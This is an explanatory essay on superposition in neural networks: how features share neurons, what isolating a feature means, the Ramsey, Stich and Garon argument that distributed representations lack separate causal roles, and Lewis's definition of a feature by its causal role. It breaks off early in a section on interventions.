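# Identifying Features in Superposed Neural Network Representations Without Isolating Them

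## Features, superposition and three meanings of isolation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the weights that connect the layers, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers passed between layers should represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent by examining the network's internals. They usually explain a network in terms of features, which are properties that the network represents and may use, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog.

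Many features don't seem to have their own piece of the network, which makes them harder to study. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by placing them along overlapping directions, and can still recover their values. Researchers call this superposition. Measuring or altering one feature is then liable to pick up or disturb others. It is not obvious that we can identify such a feature, that is, say what it is, what causes it and what it does. Whether we can depends on what counts as isolating it from the others, and on how strong a claim we want to make about it.

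### The additive model

For each input, a layer holds a list of m numbers, its activation vector h. Each entry is the activation of one neuron, so h is a point in a space of m dimensions with one axis per neuron. In the usual model every feature has a fixed direction in this space, and h is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

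Here d is the number of features, fᵢ is the value of feature i on the input, and wᵢ is its feature direction, a list of m numbers. If feature 1 is "in French" and feature 2 is "mentions a dog", a French sentence about a dog produces roughly w₁ + w₂. The values can depend on the input in arbitrarily complicated ways, but the last step, from values to h, is linear.

The linear model is an idealisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, collects counterexamples in which a network spreads a concept over a curved surface or several interacting dimensions. The survey treats the linear model as a good approximation in some settings rather than a law.

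Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that the word sometimes means a component of the network (a neuron, a direction) and sometimes a property of the input (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge). Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Vehicles may themselves be taken to be neurons, directions or parts of circuits, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the loose vocabulary to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In the additive model, wᵢ belongs to the vehicle and "in French" is the content. Much of the difficulty discussed below is about whether there is a fact about which part of h is the vehicle of this content rather than another.

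### Polysemantic neurons are not yet superposition

The discussion began with the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This does not imply that the network has more features than neurons, because neurons can be polysemantic even when two neurons represent only two features.

If feature 1 lies along the first neuron's axis and feature 2 along the second's, each neuron responds to only one feature. If both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron's activation becomes (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both neurons respond to both features. The two directions are still perpendicular. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 recovers f₁ exactly, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 recovers f₂. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this rotation in *Feature Superposition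 in Neural Networks* to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas overlap between feature directions does not.

In some parts of a network, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Rotating that space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the same network with entirely different "neurons". Inside the layers called MLPs, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neuron axes. It makes little sense to ask whether a single neuron means something in a space where nothing singles out those axes.

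Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and others found this in small models. Random starting weights happened to push several features towards the same neuron, and the training penalty kept them there.

Superposition therefore needs a definition in terms of directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) gives one with two conditions. Each feature in the set must have a direction that is not perpendicular to at least one other feature's direction, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. The rotated pair fails the first condition, and a set of overlapping directions fails the second if no decoder can recover the values.

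### Interference, and two features in one dimension

Suppose one wants the value of feature i and tries to read it off linearly, by choosing a direction v and taking the inner product of v with h. Substituting the additive model gives

v·h = (v·wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (v·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference from other features whose directions are not perpendicular to v. If the feature directions are perpendicular to each other, setting v = wᵢ removes the interference. But no choice of readouts can remove it for all features at once when there are more features than dimensions.

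The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and store them with opposite signs:

h = f₁ − f₂

A linear readout does badly here. Its R² is the share of a feature's variance that it accounts for, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Half of the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, so the best linear readout of either feature has an R² of 1/2, whatever p is.

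Now allow one nonlinear step. A ReLU, the commonest nonlinearity in neural networks, returns max(x, 0): it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, h = 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0. If only the second is, h = −1 and they are 0 and 1. If neither is, both are 0. All of that is correct. The one failure comes when both features are present, since h is then 0 and both look absent. This happens with probability p², and dividing by the variance p(1 − p) gives

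R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

That is about 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. (The ReLU readout is worse than the linear one above p = 1/3.) This example comes from Shi and colleagues, who compare sharing the dimension with giving it to f₁ alone and always reading f₂ as absent. Giving it to f₁ alone has an expected squared error of p, while sharing has one of 2p², which is fifty times smaller at p = 0.01.

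Sharing therefore causes little error when features are rarely active, but only if the readout is nonlinear. With a linear readout, a single active feature produces a false reading on its partner. The ReLU sets that reading to zero because it is negative, so errors remain only when both features are active at once, which is very rare. Researchers call features that are zero on most inputs sparse.

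A space of m dimensions has at most m perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. If all directions have length 1, no two overlap by more than μ, and at most k features are active with values between −1 and 1, then the interference on a readout along a feature's own direction is at most kμ. This bound does not depend on the total number of features. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove similar theorems for on-or-off features and a ReLU readout. For suitably spread directions, the readout identifies exactly the active features whenever no more than about √m are on, and for features that switch on at random, it succeeds with high probability when up to about m/log d are on.

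Beyond such limits the information can be lost, and then no readout can recover it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue placed in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The point alone doesn't determine the colour, but it does if we know that at most two of the three are ever present.

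### The toy models of 2022

These ideas have older roots in neuroscience and signal processing, but the present discussion goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether ordinary training would find such arrangements on its own. The team trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. The team trained two versions that differed only in whether a ReLU followed the reconstruction.

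With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the model without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when features were dense. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, it began to represent more than five, starting by arranging the less important ones in opposed pairs, as in the h = f₁ − f₂ scheme. They also ran a smaller experiment with five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model represented two of them in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon.

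To measure this sharing, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines the capacity of feature i as (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², where the sum runs over all features, including i. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others, 1/2 for a member of an opposed pair, and 2/5 for a corner of the pentagon. The paper also shows that the capacities of all features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

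Elhage and colleagues also argued that to reason about a network without holding all of it in one's head, one has to break its activity into features that make sense independently. They added that the existence of such a breakdown is not enough, because "we need to be able to access the decomposition somehow." In the toy models, the experimenters had this access because they had chosen the features and could look up the directions in the weights. In a trained language model, they would have to find both the features and their directions.

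*Toy Models of Superposition* rejects "any function of the input" as too broad a definition of a feature and "anything humans understand" as too narrow. It provisionally defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. By this definition, something is a feature of a small, crowded network because it would have its own neuron in a larger one. This is a reasonable working definition, but it defines the features of a network with superposition by reference to a network without it.

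Two later findings qualify the 2022 picture. The first is that interference between correlated features is not always noise, because it can help the network reconstruct them. Prieto and colleagues trained similar models on real text, recording which of 10,000 words appeared in each passage. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, which helped the model reconstruct each of them. For example, the presence of "December" contributed to the correct reconstruction of "Christmas".

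The second is about how far the toy models carry over to large language models. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in these models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, for the reasons above. Sparse autoencoders learn long lists of interpretable directions from activations, but their success doesn't prove it either, because such methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Superposition in language models does seem unproven, but the toy results and the large number of things a language model can tell apart make some superposition very plausible.

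### Unit, geometric and causal isolation

People who say that a superposed feature "cannot be isolated" may mean different things. The division into three meanings below is this report's own and is not standard in the field.

Unit isolation: the feature has neurons that carry no other feature.

A feature is geometrically isolated when its direction is not a weighted sum of the other features' directions. Some linear readout then responds to this feature alone.

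Causal isolation: one can change the feature while the values and effects of all other features stay as they were.

The rotated pair has geometric isolation but not unit isolation. The code h = f₁ − f₂ has neither, because the second direction is the first one reversed. Features can overlap and still be geometrically isolated. For example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap considerably, but the readout v = (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₂, so it recovers f₁ without interference. Once features outnumber dimensions, some must lose geometric isolation, but others may keep it. In the toy models, the most important features often kept a perpendicular direction while less important ones shared dimensions. Elhage and colleagues reserved the word superposition for codes in which the directions are linearly dependent, which nearly amounts to saying that at least one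 feature lacks geometric isolation. This report follows the newer definition by Prieto and colleagues, which counts any overlap from which the feature values can be recovered.

Causal isolation is harder to relate to the other two meanings because it depends on what the next layer does. Within the additive model, adding wᵢ to h is the same as raising fᵢ by one, however much the directions overlap. But overlap can change how the rest of the network reads the other features. With w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) as before, if the next layer reads feature 2 along w₂, raising f₁ by 1 raises the reading of feature 2 by 0.6. A readout without this interference exists, but the network doesn't use it, so the features are geometrically isolated without being causally isolated. Unit isolation doesn't guarantee causal isolation either. Even if each feature has its own neuron, the next layer may contain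 a neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which fires only when both features are present. Switching off feature 1 then cancels the effect of feature 2 through that neuron.

In the opposite case, sparse features are causally isolated on nearly all inputs without any geometric isolation. In h = f₁ − f₂ with ReLU readouts, switching feature 1 on while feature 2 is absent moves the first readout from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 0. The change wipes out the second readout only when feature 2 is present, which is rare. I think this case matters most for what follows, because it shows that a stricter-sounding kind of isolation can fail without the others failing.

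Recent evidence on how isolated neurons are in real language models is more encouraging than earlier results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are enough to reproduce subject–verb agreement almost completely when all the other MLP neurons are held at their average activations. This makes neurons good units for studying the task, but they may still carry other information on other inputs.

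Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse learned substitutes for an MLP layer. Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less so across their whole range of activations. For 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Unit isolation in these models looks passable for some common features at high activation but absent for many fine-grained ones.

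*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests causal isolation directly, using facts about entities such as cities. An experimenter alters whatever supposedly represents a city's country, then checks that the model's answer about the country changes and that its answers about other attributes, such as the continent, do not. The score averages the two results. A later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), includes the same test for country, continent and language. Swapping the entire activation vector fails this test completely, because everything about the city changes together. Methods that select part of the vector do better, and the results generally support the view that these attributes can be separated. However, the test covers only a few named attributes, while full causal isolation concerns every other feature, including those nobody has listed.

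### Six claims one can make about a feature

Isolation is one half of the problem. The other is what one wants to say about the feature. Shi and colleagues sort claims into six levels:

1. The feature is encoded: some decoder that looks at h predicts its value better than a decoder that does not.
2. It is readable: a decoder of a stated type recovers its value to a stated accuracy.
3. Its direction is recovered: from samples of h alone, one can find wᵢ itself, up to its sign, its scale and the order of the list.
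4. It is substitutable: replacing h with a reconstruction built from the proposed features leaves the network's behaviour intact.
5. The network causally uses it: changing the feature changes behaviour, and does so through the pathway one has claimed.
6. The account is predictive: it correctly forecasts the results of interventions that played no part in constructing it.

In the one-dimensional example, a linear readout with an R² of one half is enough to show that f₁ is encoded. If strict accuracy is required, a ReLU decoder can read the feature but a linear one cannot, so a failed linear probe would be poor evidence that the feature is missing.

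Reaching one level does not always require reaching the one below it. A decoder can recover values well without identifying which directions the network uses, and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour while getting the original computation wrong. A probe can succeed on something the network never uses. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that even random weights make combinations of features readable, though later parts of the network need not depend on those combinations.

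The one-dimensional example shows that at least the second claim can still hold without unit or geometric isolation, provided that the features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear. The fifth claim seems harder to establish without isolation. If every available way of changing one feature also disturbs others, a researcher cannot tell which feature caused the observed effect, and the sixth claim therefore has the same problem. It remains to determine which claims a researcher can establish without each kind of isolation.

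## The argument that superposed representations have no causal roles of their own

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone searched a language model for features. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that when a network stores many pieces of information in the same weights, it makes no sense to ask which piece caused a given answer. If they were right, better tools would not help, because there would be no fact to find.

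They were writing about human minds. Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, its supporters hold that information sits in the weights between units and not in strings of symbols. Ramsey, Stich and Garon asked what would become of beliefs if human memory worked that way. Van Gelder (1993), in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, sets out their argument in roughly this form:

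1. Common sense takes beliefs to be discrete, interpretable inner states that help to cause behaviour.
2. Networks that spread their information widely, and whose hidden units stand for nothing in particular, contain no such states.
3. Human memory is a network of that kind.

It follows that there are no beliefs, at least as common sense understands them. Ramsey and colleagues argued only that this conclusion follows if the claim about human memory is true, without asserting that claim. They noted that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can use it as a reason to reject connectionism. The claim about networks is the part that matters for features. If two stored beliefs cannot have separate causal roles because they share all their weights, it seems that two features that share all their neurons cannot have them either.

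### What common sense supposedly assumes

Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the claim about common sense. The claim concerns single beliefs and has little to do with modules in the sense of specialised subsystems. It has three parts.

Beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this claim is somewhat too strong, because if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. But Egan grants that common sense is committed to something like it.

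Beliefs are also semantically interpretable. Each has a content, such as that dogs have fur, and common-sense generalisations about what people will infer or do are stated in terms of these contents. The predicate "believes that dogs have fur" is therefore projectable, meaning that one can state laws about the people it describes.

The third part is that beliefs are causally active one at a time. The main example is Inspector Clouseau. The butler has told him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both, and common sense presumes that there is usually a fact about which he used. A belief he has held for months may have played no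 part in this conclusion.

Older models of memory fit this picture well. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. One can delete a node without changing the rest, and a search through the network may end without activating the node for "cats have paws".

### Networks A and B

To show what a model without propositional modularity would look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small one. Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its task was to judge sixteen propositions, ten true and six false, about dogs, cats and fish. Each proposition went in as a row of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. They trained the network by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, until it gave more than 0.9 for every truth and less than 0.1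 for every falsehood. Four of the sixteen were:

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | false |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |

The network also gave the right answers to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

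In one sense Network A has stored the sixteen propositions, since it classifies all of them correctly. But Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of it that stored "Dogs have fur". Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also affects the network's answers to many other propositions. They concluded that, for such a network, it makes no clear sense to ask whether one stored proposition helped to cause a particular answer.

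Network B was trained in the same way as network A, but with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the addition. Networks A and B had many widespread differences, none of which corresponded to the new proposition. A third network trained on a slightly different list would differ from both. So although all these networks store the information that dogs have fur, they have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe as storing it. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur are a real kind, but Ramsey and colleagues called the corresponding class of networks "a chaotically disjunctive set".

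The widespread differences between the weights of A and B do not show whether the seventeenth proposition has a record of its own, because one would expect them either way. Renumbering the four hidden units of Network A would change most entries in its list of weights without changing any of its answers, and two training runs on the same sixteen propositions can end with quite different weights if they start from different random ones. To look for a record of the seventeenth proposition, one would have to add it to a trained copy of A and study the change.

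### From shared weights to shared activity

Ramsey and colleagues observe that the network has no discrete, identifiable substructure for each proposition, and infer that the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the computation. This inference, which Egan's reconstruction isolates, is the argument's main weakness. Egan objects that the conclusion follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to have effects, which Ramsey and colleagues never argue for.

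Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, identify the idea that seems to fill the gap: if the nodes and connections that encode one representation are active, so is every other representation they encode. On this view, if Clouseau stores his beliefs about the hotel and the train in the same weights, he cannot use one belief without using the other.

As a general principle this is false, and two weights are enough to see why. Take a network that multiplies its two inputs by the weights 2 and 1 and adds the results. Let the input (1, 1) be a question about the hotel and (1, −1) a question about the train. The outputs are 3 and 1. Now split the weights into two records:

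(2, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

For the hotel question, the hotel record contributes 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and the train record contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For the train question, the hotel record contributes 0 and the train record contributes 1. Both weights carry both records and are used for both questions, yet only one record affects the output each time. Deleting the train record leaves the weights (1.5, 1.5). Both weights have changed, but only the answer about the train drops to 0, and the answer about the hotel is still 3. This corresponds to Henry forgetting about the keys and nothing else. A mixed question such as (1, 0) draws 1.5 from the hotel record and 0.5 from the train record, so the model can represent all three of the things that might have happened in Clouseau's head.

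The two questions are perpendicular. If they overlapped, each record would affect the other's answer, which is the interference described earlier. The weights alone do not determine the split. The pair (2, 1) is also the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 1), neither of which is a record of anything in particular. The first split is preferable because it lines up with the questions the network has to answer.

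Network A is a harder case. The two true codes in the table add up to the same sixteen numbers as the two false ones. Any fixed weighting of the inputs therefore gives both pairs the same total, so it cannot put both truths above a threshold and both falsehoods below it. Network A can separate them only because its hidden units are nonlinear. With nonlinear units, the contributions of different parts of the weights don't simply add up, so deleting one part may change what the rest does. The two-weight memory is a counterexample to the general principle, but it doesn't show that Network A has sixteen separable records.

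The network may have no separate state for each proposition simply because it learned more general patterns. If it correctly generalizes from its training to whether cats have legs, it may have learned that fish have one set of properties and furry animals another. The separable items, if there are any, would then be features like "is a fish", and a search for one state per proposition would miss them.

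Forster and Saidel offered their own counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though the representation is not confined to a discrete part. Ramsey replied that no feature of their model is both truly distributed and causally discrete. He was more inclined to agree with them about projectable kinds, and he offered a revised account.

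Whether Ramsey's reply works depends on what "truly distributed" means. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, Van Gelder had defined two items as superposed if the same resources represent both. (This is broader than the sense of superposition used for feature directions, since the resources may be weights as well as neurons.) The two-weight memory is fully superposed by that standard, but its records are still discrete. Ramsey could insist on a stricter standard, under which a network counts as distributed only if no way of dividing up its weights yields separately active parts. Distributed networks would then lack discrete representations by definition. But someone would have to show that trained networks are distributed in this sense, and failing to see the parts by looking at the weights does not show it.

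### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, proposed that a belief causes an action if the agent would not have acted without it. This test gives single beliefs causal roles without finding a part of the network that corresponds to each one. For example, someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash was a cause and the belief about cats was not, however the brain stores them.

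In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answers with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau's belief about the train led to his conclusion and his belief about the hotel played no part. Had he not known about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, in which case Clark's test gives the wrong result. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that would each support a conclusion.

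The same weakness appears in the two-weight memory. In this example, any output above 0.4 counts as the conclusion that the butler is lying. The mixed question (1, 0) produces an output of 2. Without the hotel record the output would be 0.5, and without the train record it would be 1.5, so the conclusion would be the same in either case. By Clark's test neither record was a cause, although together they produced the whole output.

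Stich has a good objection to the simple test, but it does not restore the conclusion that there is no fact of the matter, because his own description of the case assumes that the train belief was active and the hotel belief was not. He shows only that a single comparison with the belief removed is too crude to detect this. A finer test would keep the hotel belief inactive while removing the train belief. That requires causal isolation, and whether an intervention can isolate representations that share directions is a separate problem.

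### Whether common sense asks for this much

Other replies don't dispute the argument's account of the networks, but deny that common sense requires them to contain representations with causal roles of their own. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, observes that we describe protein folding in sentences without supposing that proteins contain sentences. Describing a person's beliefs in sentences likewise tells us little about the form of what is in their head. On Clark's view, to say that someone believes something is to comment on a whole body of skills and likely responses. The inner causes of those responses may be scattered among many subsystems, none of which contains the belief.

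Van Gelder draws a different conclusion. If connectionism is right and networks contain nothing that corresponds to discrete beliefs, he argues, then we have learned that beliefs are not discrete inner states, a view that philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle and Daniel Dennett had held on other grounds. He finds this much easier to accept than the idea that nobody has ever believed anything. He also accepts the consequence that cognitive science, as the study of inner processing, is then not the science of the whole mind.

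Egan accepts that beliefs are inner causes but denies that they must look discrete at a lower level of description. In Egan's example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure that realises it has no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is poor, because the sickle-cell mutation changes a single letter of DNA and so is highly localised. But Egan seems right that a single unit in one science can have effects even if it is a mixed collection of things in the science below it.

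Stich later doubted that the usual methods could settle this part of the dispute. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), a review of a book by Clark, he complains that philosophers, himself included, had been announcing from the armchair what ordinary people think about beliefs, when this is an empirical question. He had also come to think that little would follow from the answer. Even if common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, they could still exist, just as the planets existed when astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about them.

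Replies of this kind may well succeed in defending belief, but they offer little help in finding features. A researcher who wants to read a feature's value, or to switch the feature off, needs something inside the network to read or switch off. If "the network represents that the text is in French" only summarises how the network behaves, it may be true without identifying any such thing. The objections to the claim about networks are therefore the ones that matter for finding features.

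A companion argument by Martin Davies is closer to features because it concerns concepts instead of whole beliefs. His *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991) argues that there is at least an apparent tension between connectionism and our view of ourselves as thinkers. As Stich summarises it, when we ordinarily say that someone has a concept, we imply that a common mechanism underlies its many uses, and certain networks seem to have no such mechanism. Clark answers that having a concept is having a collection of skills, which need not share a mechanism. Something similar could be true of a feature. A network might detect French one way in a legal document and another way in a recipe. A search for the single mechanism behind "in French" would then fail, even though the network distinguishes French from other languages well.

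### Three places where the beliefs might be

Ramsey and colleagues considered three suggestions about where their networks might be keeping discrete beliefs after all.

One objection was that the code is discrete but hidden. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody looking at the memory could say where the sentence is. Someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that such a code is impossible in a network, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their case. They insist only that the critic give some reason to expect one.

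That was a fair way to assign the burden of proof in 1990. In 1993, van Gelder still joked about a connectionist whose "latest high-powered gadgetron analysis techniques" reveal beliefs invisible to the naked eye, and judged that Ramsey and colleagues had apparently defended their premise successfully. But assigning the burden this way makes the central premise a prediction that later analysis would not find separate causal roles, which is a much weaker claim than that the question of causal roles makes no sense.

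Another suggestion was that the beliefs are patterns of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), a point in a four-dimensional space, and other propositions produce other points. Ramsey and colleagues give two reasons why such a point cannot be a belief. First, people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them, as most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern is gone as soon as the input changes. Second, people have many beliefs at once, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

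The point about duration holds up well, but the point about number does not if the additive model of features is even roughly right. In that case, a single pattern can hold many representations at once.

The remaining suggestion was that a belief is the network's standing disposition to produce a certain pattern when given a certain input. Sugar is soluble even when there is no water around, and Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) even when its current input is not about dogs. A network can have many such lasting dispositions. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions are not separately active. When Clouseau considers the butler's story, his network reacts to that input. They see no sense in asking whether its disposition to react in some way to a different input, about the hotel, helped produce that reaction.

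They are right that a disposition described only by its input and output explains little about any other input, so one has to look at the structure behind it. But they then call the dispositions "functionally inseparable" because the storage is distributed, which again infers shared activity from shared weights. In the two-weight memory, the dispositions to answer the two questions have separate bases, (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and either basis can be active without the other.

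### Stored information and passing activity

Ramsey and colleagues looked for beliefs in the weights and biases because these persist between inputs. Most work on finding features concerns activation vectors, which do not. Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that stands for "the hotel is closed", and show that it is active when the model produces the conclusion that the butler is lying. They have found a passing state with a content and perhaps an effect, but not the lasting record that Ramsey and colleagues argue is missing. The success of such methods therefore does not by itself refute their argument.

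The argument loses some of its force if stored facts show up as separate features whenever the network uses them. The question about Clouseau was whether his belief about the hotel played a part on a particular occasion, and that question can have an answer even if the facts are entangled in storage. Ramsey and colleagues would reply that common sense requires the lasting belief itself to be the cause. But someone trying to explain one answer from a language model doesn't need to show that a lasting belief caused it.

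There is also some evidence about the weights, which Budding discusses in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). A network has what Davies called tacit knowledge of a rule or fact if it does not state the rule or fact anywhere, but some structure inside it corresponds to that rule or fact and guides its behaviour. Davies denied that neural networks could meet these conditions. Budding argues that language models can, and cites experiments in which Meng and colleagues altered single facts stored in a model. After they changed the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin, the model also gave fitting answers to related prompts, for instance that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

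Budding calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. Changing one fact by altering weights comes much closer than finding a direction in the activations to what Ramsey and colleagues said could not be done. But an edit might override the old record without removing it, and the model's answers about Berlin would be the same either way. To match Henry and his keys, the edit would also have to leave the model's other knowledge unchanged, not just the few facts that people think to check. A better candidate for the hidden code would be a division of all the weights into parts that are active on some inputs and idle on others, as in the two-weight memory, but found in a network not designed to have such parts.

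## Identifying a feature by its causal role when it shares every neuron

Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for the part of their network that stored a given proposition, found none, and concluded that the proposition had no causal role of its own. One can instead start by describing a feature's causal role, meaning what causes the feature and what it causes, and then look for what plays that role in the network. This may be either a single neuron or a direction that involves every neuron in a layer.

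### Several unknowns fixed together

David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains definition by role with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y and Z conferred in a bar, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z. They can't work out X first and Z afterwards, because X's part in the story mentions Z. But if the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

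More formally, suppose a theory introduces new terms t₁ to tₙ and otherwise uses only words we already understand. If we replace the new terms with variables, any list of things that makes the resulting formula true is a realization of the theory. If there is exactly one realization, t₁ names its first member, t₂ its second, and so on. This fixes all the terms in one step, much as simultaneous equations fix several unknowns, so it is not circular.

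A small theory of a language model might go like this. X is high when the text is in French. Y is high when the text ends with a yes-or-no question. Z is high when X and Y both are, and it makes "oui" a likely next word. We already understand the terms for the text and the next word, and X, Y and Z are the unknowns. Lewis's suspects are separate people, but his definition allows the things that realize a theory to share parts. Three directions that run through the same neurons could therefore realize this theory as well as three neurons could. Definition by role assumes only that the theory is true of exactly one list of things, not that those things are isolated in any way.

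If the theory is true of nothing, none of its terms names anything. Lewis says the terms of common-sense psychology "stand or fall together". But he allows for near misses. If the detective got the time of Y's visit to the attic wrong by twenty minutes, the story would still pick out Y. Simple descriptions of neural networks will nearly always need this allowance.

The theory may also be true of two different lists, and Lewis held that its terms then name nothing either. If the small theory above said only that Z is high when X and Y both are, swapping X and Y would give a second realization. The links to French and to questions rule this out. Lewis's earlier *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) argues that scientists can reasonably hope for a single realization because their existing vocabulary is so varied. It adds that anyone limited to a language of observations might well run into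 trouble. People who interpret networks are close to that position, since most of what they can describe in advance is inputs, outputs and the results of interventions.

### A counter that no memory cell holds

Some variables can be understood only through the program that uses them. For example, a loop that adds up a list of numbers might use a counter i, which starts at 0, selects the next number, rises by one on each pass, and stops the loop when it reaches the length of the list. The counter doesn't represent anything in the list or in the total. Collecting the inputs on which i gets high would show only that they are long lists. A network could have intermediate variables like this, and labelling them by the inputs that activate them most would miss what they do.

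We can identify the counter by its causal role even if no memory cell stores it separately. Suppose the machine stores the running total s and the counter i only as a = s + i in one cell and b = s − i in the other. Among the weighted sums of a and b, only (a − b)/2 rises by exactly one on each pass regardless of the numbers on the list, so that sum is the counter.

However, the choice of test cases matters. If every number on every list is 1, then s and i are always equal and b is always 0, so a/2 plus any multiple of b passes the same test. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic in a language model requires cases in which one changes and the other does not.

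### Interventions and fat hands

A feature's causal role consists of its causes and effects, so identifying the feature by that role requires testing for them. Decoding the feature is not enough, because a system may not use the information that can be decoded from it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not use it.

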